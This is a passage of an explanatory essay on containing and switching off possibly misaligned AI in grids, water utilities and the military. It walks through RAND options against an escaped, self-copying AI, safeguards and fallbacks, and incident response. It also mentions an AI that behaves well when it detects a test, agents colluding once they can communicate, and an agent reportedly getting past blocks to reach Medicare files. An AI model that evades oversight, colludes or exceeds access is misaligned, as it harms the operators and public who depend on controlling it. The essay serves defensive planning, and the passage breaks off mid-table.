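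If Sankar is right, *W* was close to zero. Michael went further, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, and Sankar credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. Error rates and workloads from before and after the change would be a better test, but neither man gave them.

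### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts under different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it publicly. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court also said the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling does not require it to buy Claude again.

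On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 law on supply-chain security (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Two judges found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, and a third dissented. The same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

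On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### Why an emergency would be different

The Pentagon had about seven months to replace Claude, a choice of similar models, and the option to keep using Claude until the new ones were ready. In an emergency, it might have had none of these. If it had discovered in March that Claude was misaligned, it would have had to fight for more than a month without an AI in those operations or keep using one it distrusted. Changing supplier might not have helped, because models from different companies can share a flaw that comes from similar training.

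The department also never had to go back to doing the work by hand. Sankar says planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it with AI in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work cut to four. Sankar's company sells the software, so he may be overstating the saving. But even if the true saving is a tenth of that, no army could lose its AI overnight and keep the same pace with the planners it has left. It would have to plan far fewer strikes, and whether that did serious harm would depend on the war.

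The removal is therefore good evidence that a large organisation can replace one model with another while it keeps operating. It provides little evidence of how much the organisation would lose by having no model at all, which is what matters if an operator has to stop an AI today.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

The calculation so far assumes that switching off the AI is expensive but certain to work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Between the two are cases where an attempt might fail. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q* prevents an expected loss of only *pqH*, so it is worth making when *p*, the probability that the AI is misaligned, is greater than *W/(qH)*. With *W* at $40 billion, *H* at $100 billion and *q* at 50%,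 the threshold is 80%. With the same *W* and *H* but *q* below 40%, the attempt isn't worth making even if the AI is certainly misaligned.

This is a serious problem for the most drastic options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers an AI that has escaped human control, is spreading worldwide and is about to cause a catastrophe. No known AI has come close to this, and a dispatch AI on a utility's own servers would be much easier to stop. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and examines three global ones that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

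A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the computers running the AI might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength and data centres may have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could do more harm to people than to the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

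**Shutting down the internet.** This could stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, but the internet has no single switch. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** The companies that run the internet's backbone could all stop announcing which addresses their networks can reach. That would cut off nearly everyone, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and they would have to act together.
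- **Names.** The domain name system turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical target. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. An AI that used the numerical addresses directly would not need the lookups.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

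All three would slow the AI down without removing it. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, while coping with the loss of payments, public safety systems and industrial controls that rely on the internet. Society's dependence on the internet makes *W* enormous, and the AI's ability to find other routes keeps *q* low.

**Specialised AI.** One proposal is to release "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue AI's copies. The hunter would have an important advantage because governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to break into machines to get computing power. But to win, the hunter may need more freedom than tight human control allows, and that may make it hard to control afterwards.

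Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but still considers it highly speculative. The paper covers only what one country could do alone at short notice. Vermeer argues that governments that had planned with partners beforehand could instead rely on quick local and national responses, which would do less damage.

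## Designing systems so that an AI failure stays small

Shutting down the internet is a last resort for when the AI has already spread. An operator has less drastic options before it installs an AI, when it can still decide what the AI will be able to break. Some reduce *H*, the harm a misaligned AI can do, and others reduce *W*, the harm from withdrawing it.

Reducing *H* raises the chance of misalignment at which the operator should switch the AI off. With *W* at 5, cutting *H* from 100 to 10 raises this threshold from 5% to 50%. The operator is better off despite the higher threshold. If the AI was 20% likely to be misaligned, the operator previously had to accept a loss of 5 by switching it off. Now the operator can leave the AI running while investigating, with an expected loss of 2.

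### A small water utility

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) describes a fictional water utility that makes a good test case. Its booster pump stations maintain pressure where water has to travel uphill or a long way, and each station also adds treatment chemicals. The utility has little money and few staff, who may drive one to two hours to reach a remote station. It has won a grant and plans to control the pumps through a cloud service.

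Suppose the utility goes further and buys an AI that decides when the pumps run, to cut the electricity bill. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a similar product, which continuously adjusts pumping, aeration and chemical dosing, while staff can still take manual control. Suppose also that the utility's AI is misaligned, in that it has learned to cut the bill but gives too little weight to wear on the pumps or to the water that firefighters may need.

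Idaho National Laboratory (INL), where Wright and Lampe work, developed cyber-informed engineering for the related problem of cyberattacks. The method assumes that a determined attacker will get into any digital system, so engineers should design the physical system to suffer little damage or fail safely (Menser, 2025, *Securing water systems against cyber-threats*). The first of its twelve principles is that engineers should list the worst outcomes before they consider how likely each one is.

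In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, Lampe and Wright (2024) describe a fictional utility that can accept losing service for less than a day, but not damage to equipment it needs. In one bad case, an attacker switches the pumps on and off quickly until they break, and the outage lasts 18 months. An AI that switched the pumps with every small change in the electricity price could do the same damage without an attacker.

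INL designed the method for cyberattacks, but much of it works against AI failures too. A device that keeps a pump from restarting too soon works the same way whether the command comes from an intruder, a software bug or a misaligned AI, so the utility doesn't have to know which one sent it. INL's pump station is a training exercise, though, so it illustrates the reasoning but doesn't measure how much damage the method prevents.

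The voluntary guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published in December 2025 starts with the AI rather than the pumps. Its four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether AI suits the task, govern and test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The utility could use INL's method to decide what must never happen, and this guidance to decide how to buy, test and supervise the AI.

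### Fewer permissions and simpler equipment

To save electricity, the AI needs to read the tank levels and start and stop the pumps, but it doesn't need to change the chlorine dose, the alarm settings or its own permissions. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, note that a controller may let other devices read and overwrite each value it holds. They advise making a value read-only if nothing on the network should ever change it. The AI could then read the low-water alarm limit but not lower it.

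Narrow permissions keep the AI from causing harm outside its task. They also rule out savings the AI could have made there, for instance on chemicals. They can fail because staff keep adding permissions as they find new uses for the AI. They also fail when a permitted action does harm. For example, an AI can wreck a pump by starting it sixty times an hour, and permission to start pumps is the one it needs most.

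The utility can also buy equipment with fewer functions to misuse. A variable-speed drive saves energy by running a pump only as fast as necessary, but it may take commands and settings over the network. A simple relay can only turn the pump on or off. In Lampe and Wright's case, the team chose the relay because the pump didn't need several speeds. Choosing a relay removes a whole class of bad commands, but it also gives up energy savings, which the AI was supposed to provide. As a compromise, Lampe and Gold suggest a drive that staff configure with physical switches on the device.

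### Physical limits

A relay with a timer would protect the pumps from rapid switching. If it enforces 15 minutes between starts, a pump can start at most four times an hour, even if the AI orders sixty starts. The utility in the workbook wants such a control to depend on physics, stay off the network, be visible to staff and fit in with existing protections.

Lampe and Gold sort engineered controls into three kinds. The examples here are for the water utility.

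| Kind of control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | Takes over a job from digital equipment | A float in the tank starts the pump |
| Redundancy | Works alongside digital equipment | The pump runs only if the AI and a pressure switch both allow it |
| Boundary | Enforces an outer limit | A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high |

Each device is cheap, but the utility has to buy, install and maintain one at every station. Lampe and Gold say that engineered controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for one situation. A timer, for example, does nothing about low chlorine. It can fail if a technician sets it wrongly, bypasses it during a repair and forgets to reconnect it, or never notices that it has worn out. It may also block a restart that firefighters urgently need.

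Slow errors are harder to limit. Suppose the AI keeps every tank at 35% full instead of 70% to wait for cheaper electricity tomorrow. No pump switches too often and no pipe bursts, but the town would run out of water if there were a fire tonight. A second float could override the AI and start the pump whenever the tank falls below 60%. This works only if an engineer has thought of the danger beforehand and can express it as a water level.

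A regional grid's reserve is spare capacity spread across many power stations, so no single sensor can measure it. A short conventional program could add up the spare capacity and reject any AI schedule that leaves less than a fixed minimum. Engineers can check such a program line by line, but it will still fail if its inputs are wrong. For example, if it counts imports from neighbouring grids that will have nothing to spare in a heatwave, it will approve an AI schedule that makes the same mistake.

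### Bounded autonomy

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* proposes "bounded autonomy", in which the amount of human control depends on the task. One AI system may have to switch between modes or use several at once. The paper argues that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough, because AI copes well with ordinary variation but poorly with surprises.

| Mode | The person's role | Tasks the paper gives | At the water utility |
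|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | Small pressure adjustments |
| Supervision | Watches and can take over | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Daily pump schedules |
| Approval | Must agree before the AI acts | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Refilling the network after a power cut |
| Command | Sets the goals and limits | Crises and disaster recovery | Rationing water in a drought |

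This works better than a single rule for the whole utility, because staff who had to approve every pump start would soon stop reading the requests. The paper accepts full automation for low-risk routine work and for tasks where people are too slow to act, as long as the system has built-in safety limits and fallbacks. It cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. The utility depends more on these safeguards, such as relays and valves, when people can do less to intervene.

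The weak point is the switch between modes, because somebody has to recognise that steady operation has turned into a crisis. An AI that runs the tanks low without anyone noticing makes everything look steady, so it would stay under light supervision while it did the most harm. The signal to switch should therefore come from outside the AI, perhaps from a float in a tank or a heatwave warning. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't test whether operators switch in time. It also doesn't assume that people are reliable in a crisis, when stress and too much information impair their judgement.

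### Separating networks

CISA recommends "push-based" designs, in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent way back in. The utility's pumps would report their readings, the AI would produce a schedule on another network, and a person would enter it. A misaligned AI could still give bad advice, but neither it nor an attacker who had taken it over could send a command.

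This barrier removes very little of the benefit of an AI that only forecasts or advises, such as CISA's example of a system that predicts equipment failures using read-only data. But it removes most of the benefit of an AI that runs the pumps, because someone has to type in every change. The utility could instead install a gateway that accepts only two commands, start and stop, and limits how often it accepts them. The gateway is a weaker barrier than having no connection, because it is software that someone can misconfigure.

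Dividing the network also limits how far a failure spreads. If the utility has 20 stations in four equal zones and gives each zone its own controller and password, a fault in one zone's controller affects five stations. The stations also need to work when the cloud service goes down. Lampe and Wright list that service as a new dependency that the upgrade creates. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their AI can run on the utility's premises without a constant internet connection.

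Separating the zones makes the whole system harder to monitor, so staff at headquarters may learn late that one zone is draining another's tank. A forgotten connection, such as a modem that a contractor left behind for remote repairs, can also undo the separation. And if all four zones run the same model, they can still make the same mistake at the same time.

### Staged updates

The utility could install each update at one station, then at five, then at the rest. If a bad update caused a noticeable fault quickly, it would affect one station instead of 20. This requires the utility to control its own updates. Lampe and Wright tell the owner to ask the supplier how patches arrive and whether the owner can reject one. If the AI runs in the supplier's cloud, every customer may get the new model on the same night.

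The length of each stage matters too. Suppose an updated AI misbehaves only on very hot days, and the region has five of those a year. If those days fell at random, a two-week trial would have about an 18% chance of including one, and a three-month trial about 76%. But hot days come in summer, so a winter trial of either length would miss the flaw. The utility could keep a few stations on the old version through a whole summer, so that at least those stations would not have the flaw.

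The main drawback is delay, because an update may also fix a security flaw, and every station that waits for it stays open to attackers who know about the flaw. CrowdStrike sent its files to everyone at once for a similar reason, since they described new kinds of attack. Suppliers could help by separating urgent security fixes from changes to the model's behaviour, so that a utility can install the fixes immediately and spend months testing the changes.

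### Buying from two developers

CNAS recommends that agencies using AI in sensitive settings "consider procuring from at least two independent developers". If one model dominates national security work, misalignment in that model could become a single point of failure. CNAS also wants agencies to be able to use one model to audit another, which works only if the two are independent and about equally capable. CNAS wrote this advice for national security agencies, which have far more money than a small water utility.

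A utility could put a different model in each half of its stations, which limits how much one bad model can damage. It could instead have one model check the other's plans, which can catch a bad plan before it reaches a pump. Or it could keep the second model as a spare, so that it can replace a suspect model without returning to manual work. All three options require a second contract, more testing and staff who understand both products. They also depend on the two models failing in different ways.

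Software engineers have long experience with the assumption that redundant systems fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a vote of three should almost never be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

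Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

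The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but sometimes wrong after a computer rounds the numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and in an early analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared mistakes because the difficulty was in the problem itself. AI developers also face the same hard problems as one another, and they share training data and methods.

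The experiment showed a benefit from diversity, although it is often remembered as a defeat for it. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of a million tests. In a group of three chosen at random, two or more would have failed together in about 37, so a majority vote would have been about 19 times as reliable as a single program. If the failures had been independent, it would have been more than 600 times as reliable. The utility would therefore be right to value a second model, but it would be wrong to multiply the two failure rates together as if the failures were independent.

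Knight and Leveson were cautious about how far the result extends. They tested one problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that separate versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical systems need. To check whether its two models fail together once in a million hours, a utility would have to watch them for more than a century.

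Cost used to be another obstacle, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. A utility could cheaply have an AI write three conventional pump controllers. But if the same model writes all three, it may put the same fault in each.

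### What to do when two models disagree

A second opinion is most useful when there is a safe response to disagreement, because the system then doesn't have to determine which opinion is right. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

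If the water utility's models disagree about a pump, the floats can similarly run it until someone investigates. A grid operator can't safely stop the system, because electricity supply has to match demand every second. If two dispatch AIs disagree, the operator needs a third source of schedules, such as a conventional program, or staff who can still do the scheduling themselves.

The check creates work even when nothing is wrong, because two sound models will often prefer different plans. If staff have to look into every difference, they will start to approve them without investigating, but if the utility ignores small differences, a misaligned model can do harm in small steps. The utility should also keep the models from exchanging messages, since OpenAI's agents cooperated once they found a way to communicate.

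### What a lower β is worth

Suppose three neighbouring water utilities can lend one another water and crews. Each has a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure, and if all three fail together, the damage is $50 million. The beta-factor model gives these results, where β is the share of failures that come from a common cause:

| β | Chance that all three fail in a year | Expected loss per year |
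|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | $500,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.02 | About 1 in 5,000 | $10,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 |

Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.02 makes a joint failure one-fifth as likely and saves the three utilities a total of $40,000 a year. Joint failure is still about 200 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. Most of the gain comes from the earlier step from a single model, whose every failure is shared, to a β of 0.1. For three regional grids that would together lose $5 billion in a joint failure, the same cut is worth $4 million a year, which could easily pay for a second supplier.

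Making each AI five times as reliable while leaving β at 0.1 would reduce joint failures by the same amount. It would also prevent most of the failures that hit only one utility, which lowering β would not do. So the utilities should compare the price of a second supplier with the price of better testing.

Using models from two developers may not lower β to 0.02. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, when one program failed a test, another program chosen at random failed the same test about 1.8% of the time, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.02. But the nine language models that judged relations between sentences had a β of about 0.16. The two figures come from very different tasks, and neither measures shared goals, but they suggest that adding a second language model lowers β less than adding something unlike a language model. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware designers,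 who look for ways their backups could fail together and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the backups different.

### A fallback that shares nothing with the AI

CISA advises operators to keep a way to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises them to set thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's output falls below a safety standard, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. For the water utility, conventional automation means floats and timers at each station, and manual control means a switch on the pump that a person can set to "hand", "off" or "auto".

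In November 2023, attackers shut down equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. No AI was involved, but a utility that had to stop a misaligned AI would also need to be able to run manually. Menser explains that old analogue equipment makes this switch easy, but calls this "only a temporary advantage" because new water systems will rely on networked digital controls. A utility that installs AI as part of a general upgrade may therefore remove its manual fallback at the same time.

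Time and staffing also limit manual operation. In Lampe and Wright's case, the utility has a contract that lets it staff manual operation for up to two weeks, after which it needs emergency workers. If each of 20 stations needs one visit a day and a visit takes two hours including the drive, the utility needs 40 hours of work a day, or five full-time people. Floats and timers need far fewer people. They use more electricity than the AI would, but the utility can probably tolerate that for months.

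The fallback must not depend on anything that could fail along with the AI. If it reads the same level sensor as the AI, a stuck sensor disables both. If staff log in to it through the supplier's cloud, they lose access when the cloud goes down. The handover can also cause problems. If all 20 stations go back to floats at the same moment and most tanks are low, the pumps may all start together and overload the power supply. A different delay at each station would prevent that. Staff also have to practise using the fallback, because they can't be sure it works until they have tried it.

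### When separate safeguards share a weakness

The utility now has several layers of protection, but counting them can overstate how well it is protected. Suppose three safeguards each fail on one occasion in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 occasions. But if a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared sensor, all three fail together about once in 49 occasions.

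| Shared weakness | What could fail together |
|---|---|
| A level sensor that sticks | The AI, the model that checks it and the low-water alarm |
| A contractor who sets every timer wrongly | The physical limits at all 20 stations |
| A wrong estimate of peak demand | The minimum tank level, the alarm limits and the tests of new models |
| Staff who no longer visit the stations | Manual control and the discovery of worn-out devices |

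In the last row, the utility's chlorine equipment is manual at first, so staff see the chemical tank whenever they visit. Lampe and Wright ask what would happen if the utility automated the equipment and the screen showed plenty of chlorine while the tank was empty. Automation would save driving time by eliminating these visits, which had been a safeguard even though nobody had listed them as one.

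CNAS proposes looking for such gaps by giving a team of testers the same access that a misaligned model would have and having them try to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. At the utility, an engineer could use the AI's controls, connected to a test station, to try to empty a tank or break a pump. This tests the whole arrangement instead of one device at a time, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether the real AI is misaligned, which the utility has no good way to find out. The testers will still miss attacks they don't think of, and a very capable model might think of more than they do.

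### What the limits give up

Almost every measure takes back some of the speed or savings that made the AI attractive. Suppose an unrestricted AI would save the water utility $200,000 a year. These invented costs are for one utility:

| Measure | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Timers on the pumps | $2,000 |
| Higher minimum tank level | $30,000 |
| Staff approval of unusual plans | $25,000 |
| Staged updates | $8,000 |
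| Second model as a check | $60,000 |
| Separate fallback | $40,000 |

Together they cost $165,000 and leave a gain of $35,000. The timers are clearly worth buying, since they guard against an 18-month outage for almost nothing. The second model is the hardest to justify because it costs this one utility more than all three neighbours together would save by cutting β from 0.1 to 0.02, though it may also catch failures that affect only one of them. A small utility might reasonably skip it and spend the money on the fallback, but a regional grid should probably buy it.

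CISA tells operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. A timer that fills the tanks at night, when electricity is cheap, might save the utility $150,000 of the $200,000. The AI would then save only another $50,000, which is less than its safeguards would cost. On these figures, the utility should use the AI only for advice or not buy it.

Operators may skip the calculation, however. Steffenson writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that the organisations most exposed to sabotage also have the strongest short-term reasons to connect everything. Digital connections are cheap and save money immediately, while the value of resilience is hard to measure until it is needed. Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming better value as constant digital defence gets more expensive, but gives no figures and works for INL, which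 promotes this kind of redesign.

The trade-off is harder for an army because it often wants AI for its speed. A water utility loses a little money if its AI waits ten minutes for approval, but an air defence crew with one minute to decide could lose the aircraft or city it is protecting. The crew therefore has to rely more on limits that take no time to apply, such as restrictions on what the system may fire at.

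## Preparing for response and recovery, and who must pay for it

Good design limits the damage a faulty AI can do, but somebody still has to deal with its failures. On the third day of a heatwave, a shift supervisor at the grid operator from the opening example sees that the dispatch AI's plan for the evening relies on 800 megawatts (MW) of imports. The neighbouring grid's operator has just phoned to say that it has no power to spare.

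### Six steps from suspicion to restart

The table shows what has to happen next, with one sensible way to divide the decisions.

| Step | Who decides | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Shift supervisor | A measure of reserves that doesn't come from the AI |
| Find the cause | Engineers, with the AI's supplier and the national cybersecurity agency | Logs that neither the AI nor an intruder can change |
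| Isolate the AI | Shift supervisor | A switch that blocks the AI's commands but keeps the sensor readings |
| Move to the fallback | Shift supervisor | Conventional scheduling software and enough trained staff on call |
| Restore lost supply | Head of the control room, with the government ranking customers in a long shortage | Power stations that can start alone, and a list of who gets power first |
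| Decide whether the AI returns | The operator's board and its regulator | Written conditions for its return |

The supervisor needs written authority to isolate the AI without asking anyone. Supervisors will probably wait too long unless management has promised not to punish a reasonable false alarm, because a needless shutdown is easy to blame on someone and nobody may notice the blackout that a timely shutdown prevented.

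The supervisor also shouldn't wait for a diagnosis. Suppose the operator has decided that the AI is worth switching off when it is more than 40% likely to be doing serious harm. The engineers think there is a 20% chance that it is misaligned, a 15% chance that an intruder controls it and a 10% chance that a bad update broke it. None of these reaches 40%, but switching the AI off would stop the harm in all three cases, so the supervisor should compare their total, 45%, with the threshold.

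### Telling an AI failure from a cyberattack

Once the system is isolated, the cause matters more. If the cause was an intruder, they may still be in the network and may have reached the fallback, so staff have to check the fallback and change passwords. If the model itself is at fault, other operators that use it need a warning the same day.

A useful check is to run a clean copy of the model on a sealed-off machine, with the same inputs the suspect copy received. If the clean copy produces the same bad schedule, the fault is probably in the model or its inputs. If it doesn't, someone may have tampered with the installed copy. The check isn't conclusive, because a misaligned model might recognise the test and behave well.

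A dispute in Australia shows how long diagnosis can take. In June 2026, while OpenAI was running training exercises, one of its agents reached files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around repeated blocks to get "unauthorized access". But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived versions of the site suggest its own code directed visitors to an entrance with no login. OpenAI said its models had taken unintended actions but did not specify which. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

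The government learned of the breach through a public inbox, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays among officials afterwards. To avoid similar delays, a grid operator should have a phone number, before an incident, for someone at its AI supplier who can answer at night, and the supplier should have the control room's number.

### What manual operation achieved in Ukraine

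The best-known test of manual operation on a power grid came on 23 December 2015, when attackers working without AI broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They took over control-room computers and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to roughly 225,000 customers. They also disabled the devices that carried commands to some substations, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with fake calls.

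The distributors sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, although the control systems took months to recover fully. Manual restoration worked because the breakers still had hand controls and the staff knew how to use them. The rest of the national grid was also still running, so the staff only had to reconnect customers to it.

A larger attack would have been much harder to reverse. Suppose an operator has 30 crews and each visit takes an hour. The crews can reach 30 substations in one hour but need 20 hours to reach 600. If the batteries that power the substations' controls last eight hours, most of the 600 substations will lose power to their controls before a crew arrives.

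Manual dispatch is also harder than closing breakers, because dispatchers have to match supply to demand continuously until the AI or a replacement is running. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence for keeping hand controls and trained crews, but weak evidence that people could take over an AI's scheduling for a week.

### Restarting a grid from total shutdown

If the heatwave shortage brings down the whole grid, the operator needs a black start, which means restoring a grid that has no power at all. Most large power stations need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A black start therefore begins with the few that can start alone:

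1. A hydroelectric plant or a small gas turbine starts up on batteries or a diesel generator.
2. It sends power along one line to a larger station, which uses that power to start.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks, so that demand never outruns supply.
4. Several such islands grow separately, and operators join them once their voltage and frequency match.

The blocks have to be small because a newly restarted island is easily destabilized. Connecting 20 MW of customers raises the load by 10% on an island carrying 200 MW, but by almost nothing on a grid the size of Spain's. The jump can be bigger than expected after a long outage, because every fridge and air conditioner in the block starts at once.

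Neighbouring countries can make a grid's recovery much faster. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain drew power from France and Morocco while its own plants restarted. That help won't be available if a heatwave has caused the neighbouring grids to fail too.

Black-start plants can fail together too. In February 2021, extreme cold brought the Texas grid within minutes of total collapse, and more than half of its black-start units had trouble starting or running at some point. The grid did not collapse, so whether the remaining units could have restarted it was never tested. An operator that lets its dispatch AI run these plants in normal times should make sure staff can start them without it.

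### When the AI can come back

Gruetzemacher argues that operators should remove the threat before they lift the measures that contain it, because otherwise they will face the same threat again. Removing it might only require reinstalling the old version after a bad update, but could be very hard if a misaligned AI has been copying itself, since a dormant copy might restart once the network is back.

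The dispatch AI is relatively easy to restore. Its engineers should be able to reproduce the fault, show that the repaired model handles the same heatwave correctly, and return it to service in an advisory role before letting it send instructions. If they never find the cause, the board has to decide how long to keep paying for the fallback.

By then the operator has already paid for the disruption of switching off, so the only further cost of staying off is that of running without the AI. Suppose that is $1 million a day, while a misaligned AI would do $100 million of damage. If there is still a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, turning it back on carries an expected loss of $10 million. Five more days of investigation would cost $5 million, which is worth paying if they would cut that chance to below 5%.

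### Testing a fallback before an emergency

An operator can test its fallback by running without the AI for a set time and measuring how much of its normal service it maintains. A grid operator could measure the share of demand it supplies, and a water utility could measure the share of homes with normal pressure.

The measurement also gives an estimate of *W*, the harm from withdrawing the AI, which operators otherwise have to guess. Suppose a grid with 20,000 MW of demand would keep 92% of its service without the AI during three days of hot weather. The missing 8% is 1,600 MW, or about 115,000 megawatt-hours over the three days. If each lost megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000, *W* is about $1.15 billion.

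No operator should black out 8% of its customers to learn this. An operator can start by running without the AI for four hours on a mild Sunday and build up to several days, switching the AI back on if reserves fall below a fixed level. For the worst conditions, it can run a shadow test. Staff write a schedule without seeing the AI's, and engineering software checks whether their schedule would have worked. A shadow test is safe, but it won't reveal a dead phone line or a broken panel.

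The test should also disconnect everything that reads the AI's output, and sometimes fall on a night shift without warning. One good result isn't enough, since a fallback that fails one time in five will still pass three tests in a row about half the time. A yearly drill may also be too rare, since the Polish doctors found fewer growths on their own after only three months of working with an AI.

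Grid operators in North America already have a similar duty. The mandatory standard EOP-008 requires the larger ones to test the backup for their main control centre every year for at least two continuous hours. Two hours is too short to reveal staff fatigue or a slow loss of reserves, and if both control centres run the same dispatch AI, the test doesn't show how operators would run the grid without it.

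### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A national government would face the same steps with less information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

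At the start of the exercise, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide, with no known motive.

The players' biggest problem in the opening round was that the right response depended on who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, if it was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences around infrastructure.

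Participants also lacked the means to do much of what they wanted. Every group tried to shut down infected equipment, but participants thought the government had little ability to do this selectively. They had no good list of which infrastructure to unplug first, and they didn't know how to attack the AI. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone networks they needed to coordinate.

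Three capabilities came out as priorities:

- **Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks**, to identify the attacker and develop countermeasures. Much of the expertise is in private companies, so this may need partnerships with AI developers.
- **More resilient infrastructure**, including secure communications and backup systems.
- **A detailed response plan**, with a way to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down.

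The exercise is useful evidence about what experienced people would look for and not find. It doesn't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the story. It also didn't test whether the three capabilities would have helped, though Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of them. A related RAND report, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), likewise recommends more war games and stronger infrastructure.

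### Matching the response to the severity

Gruetzemacher's 2026 proposal is an attempt at the kind of plan those players wanted. It sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt society. Within each class, it separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control.

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an AI that resists | Damage from the response itself |
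|---|---|---|---|
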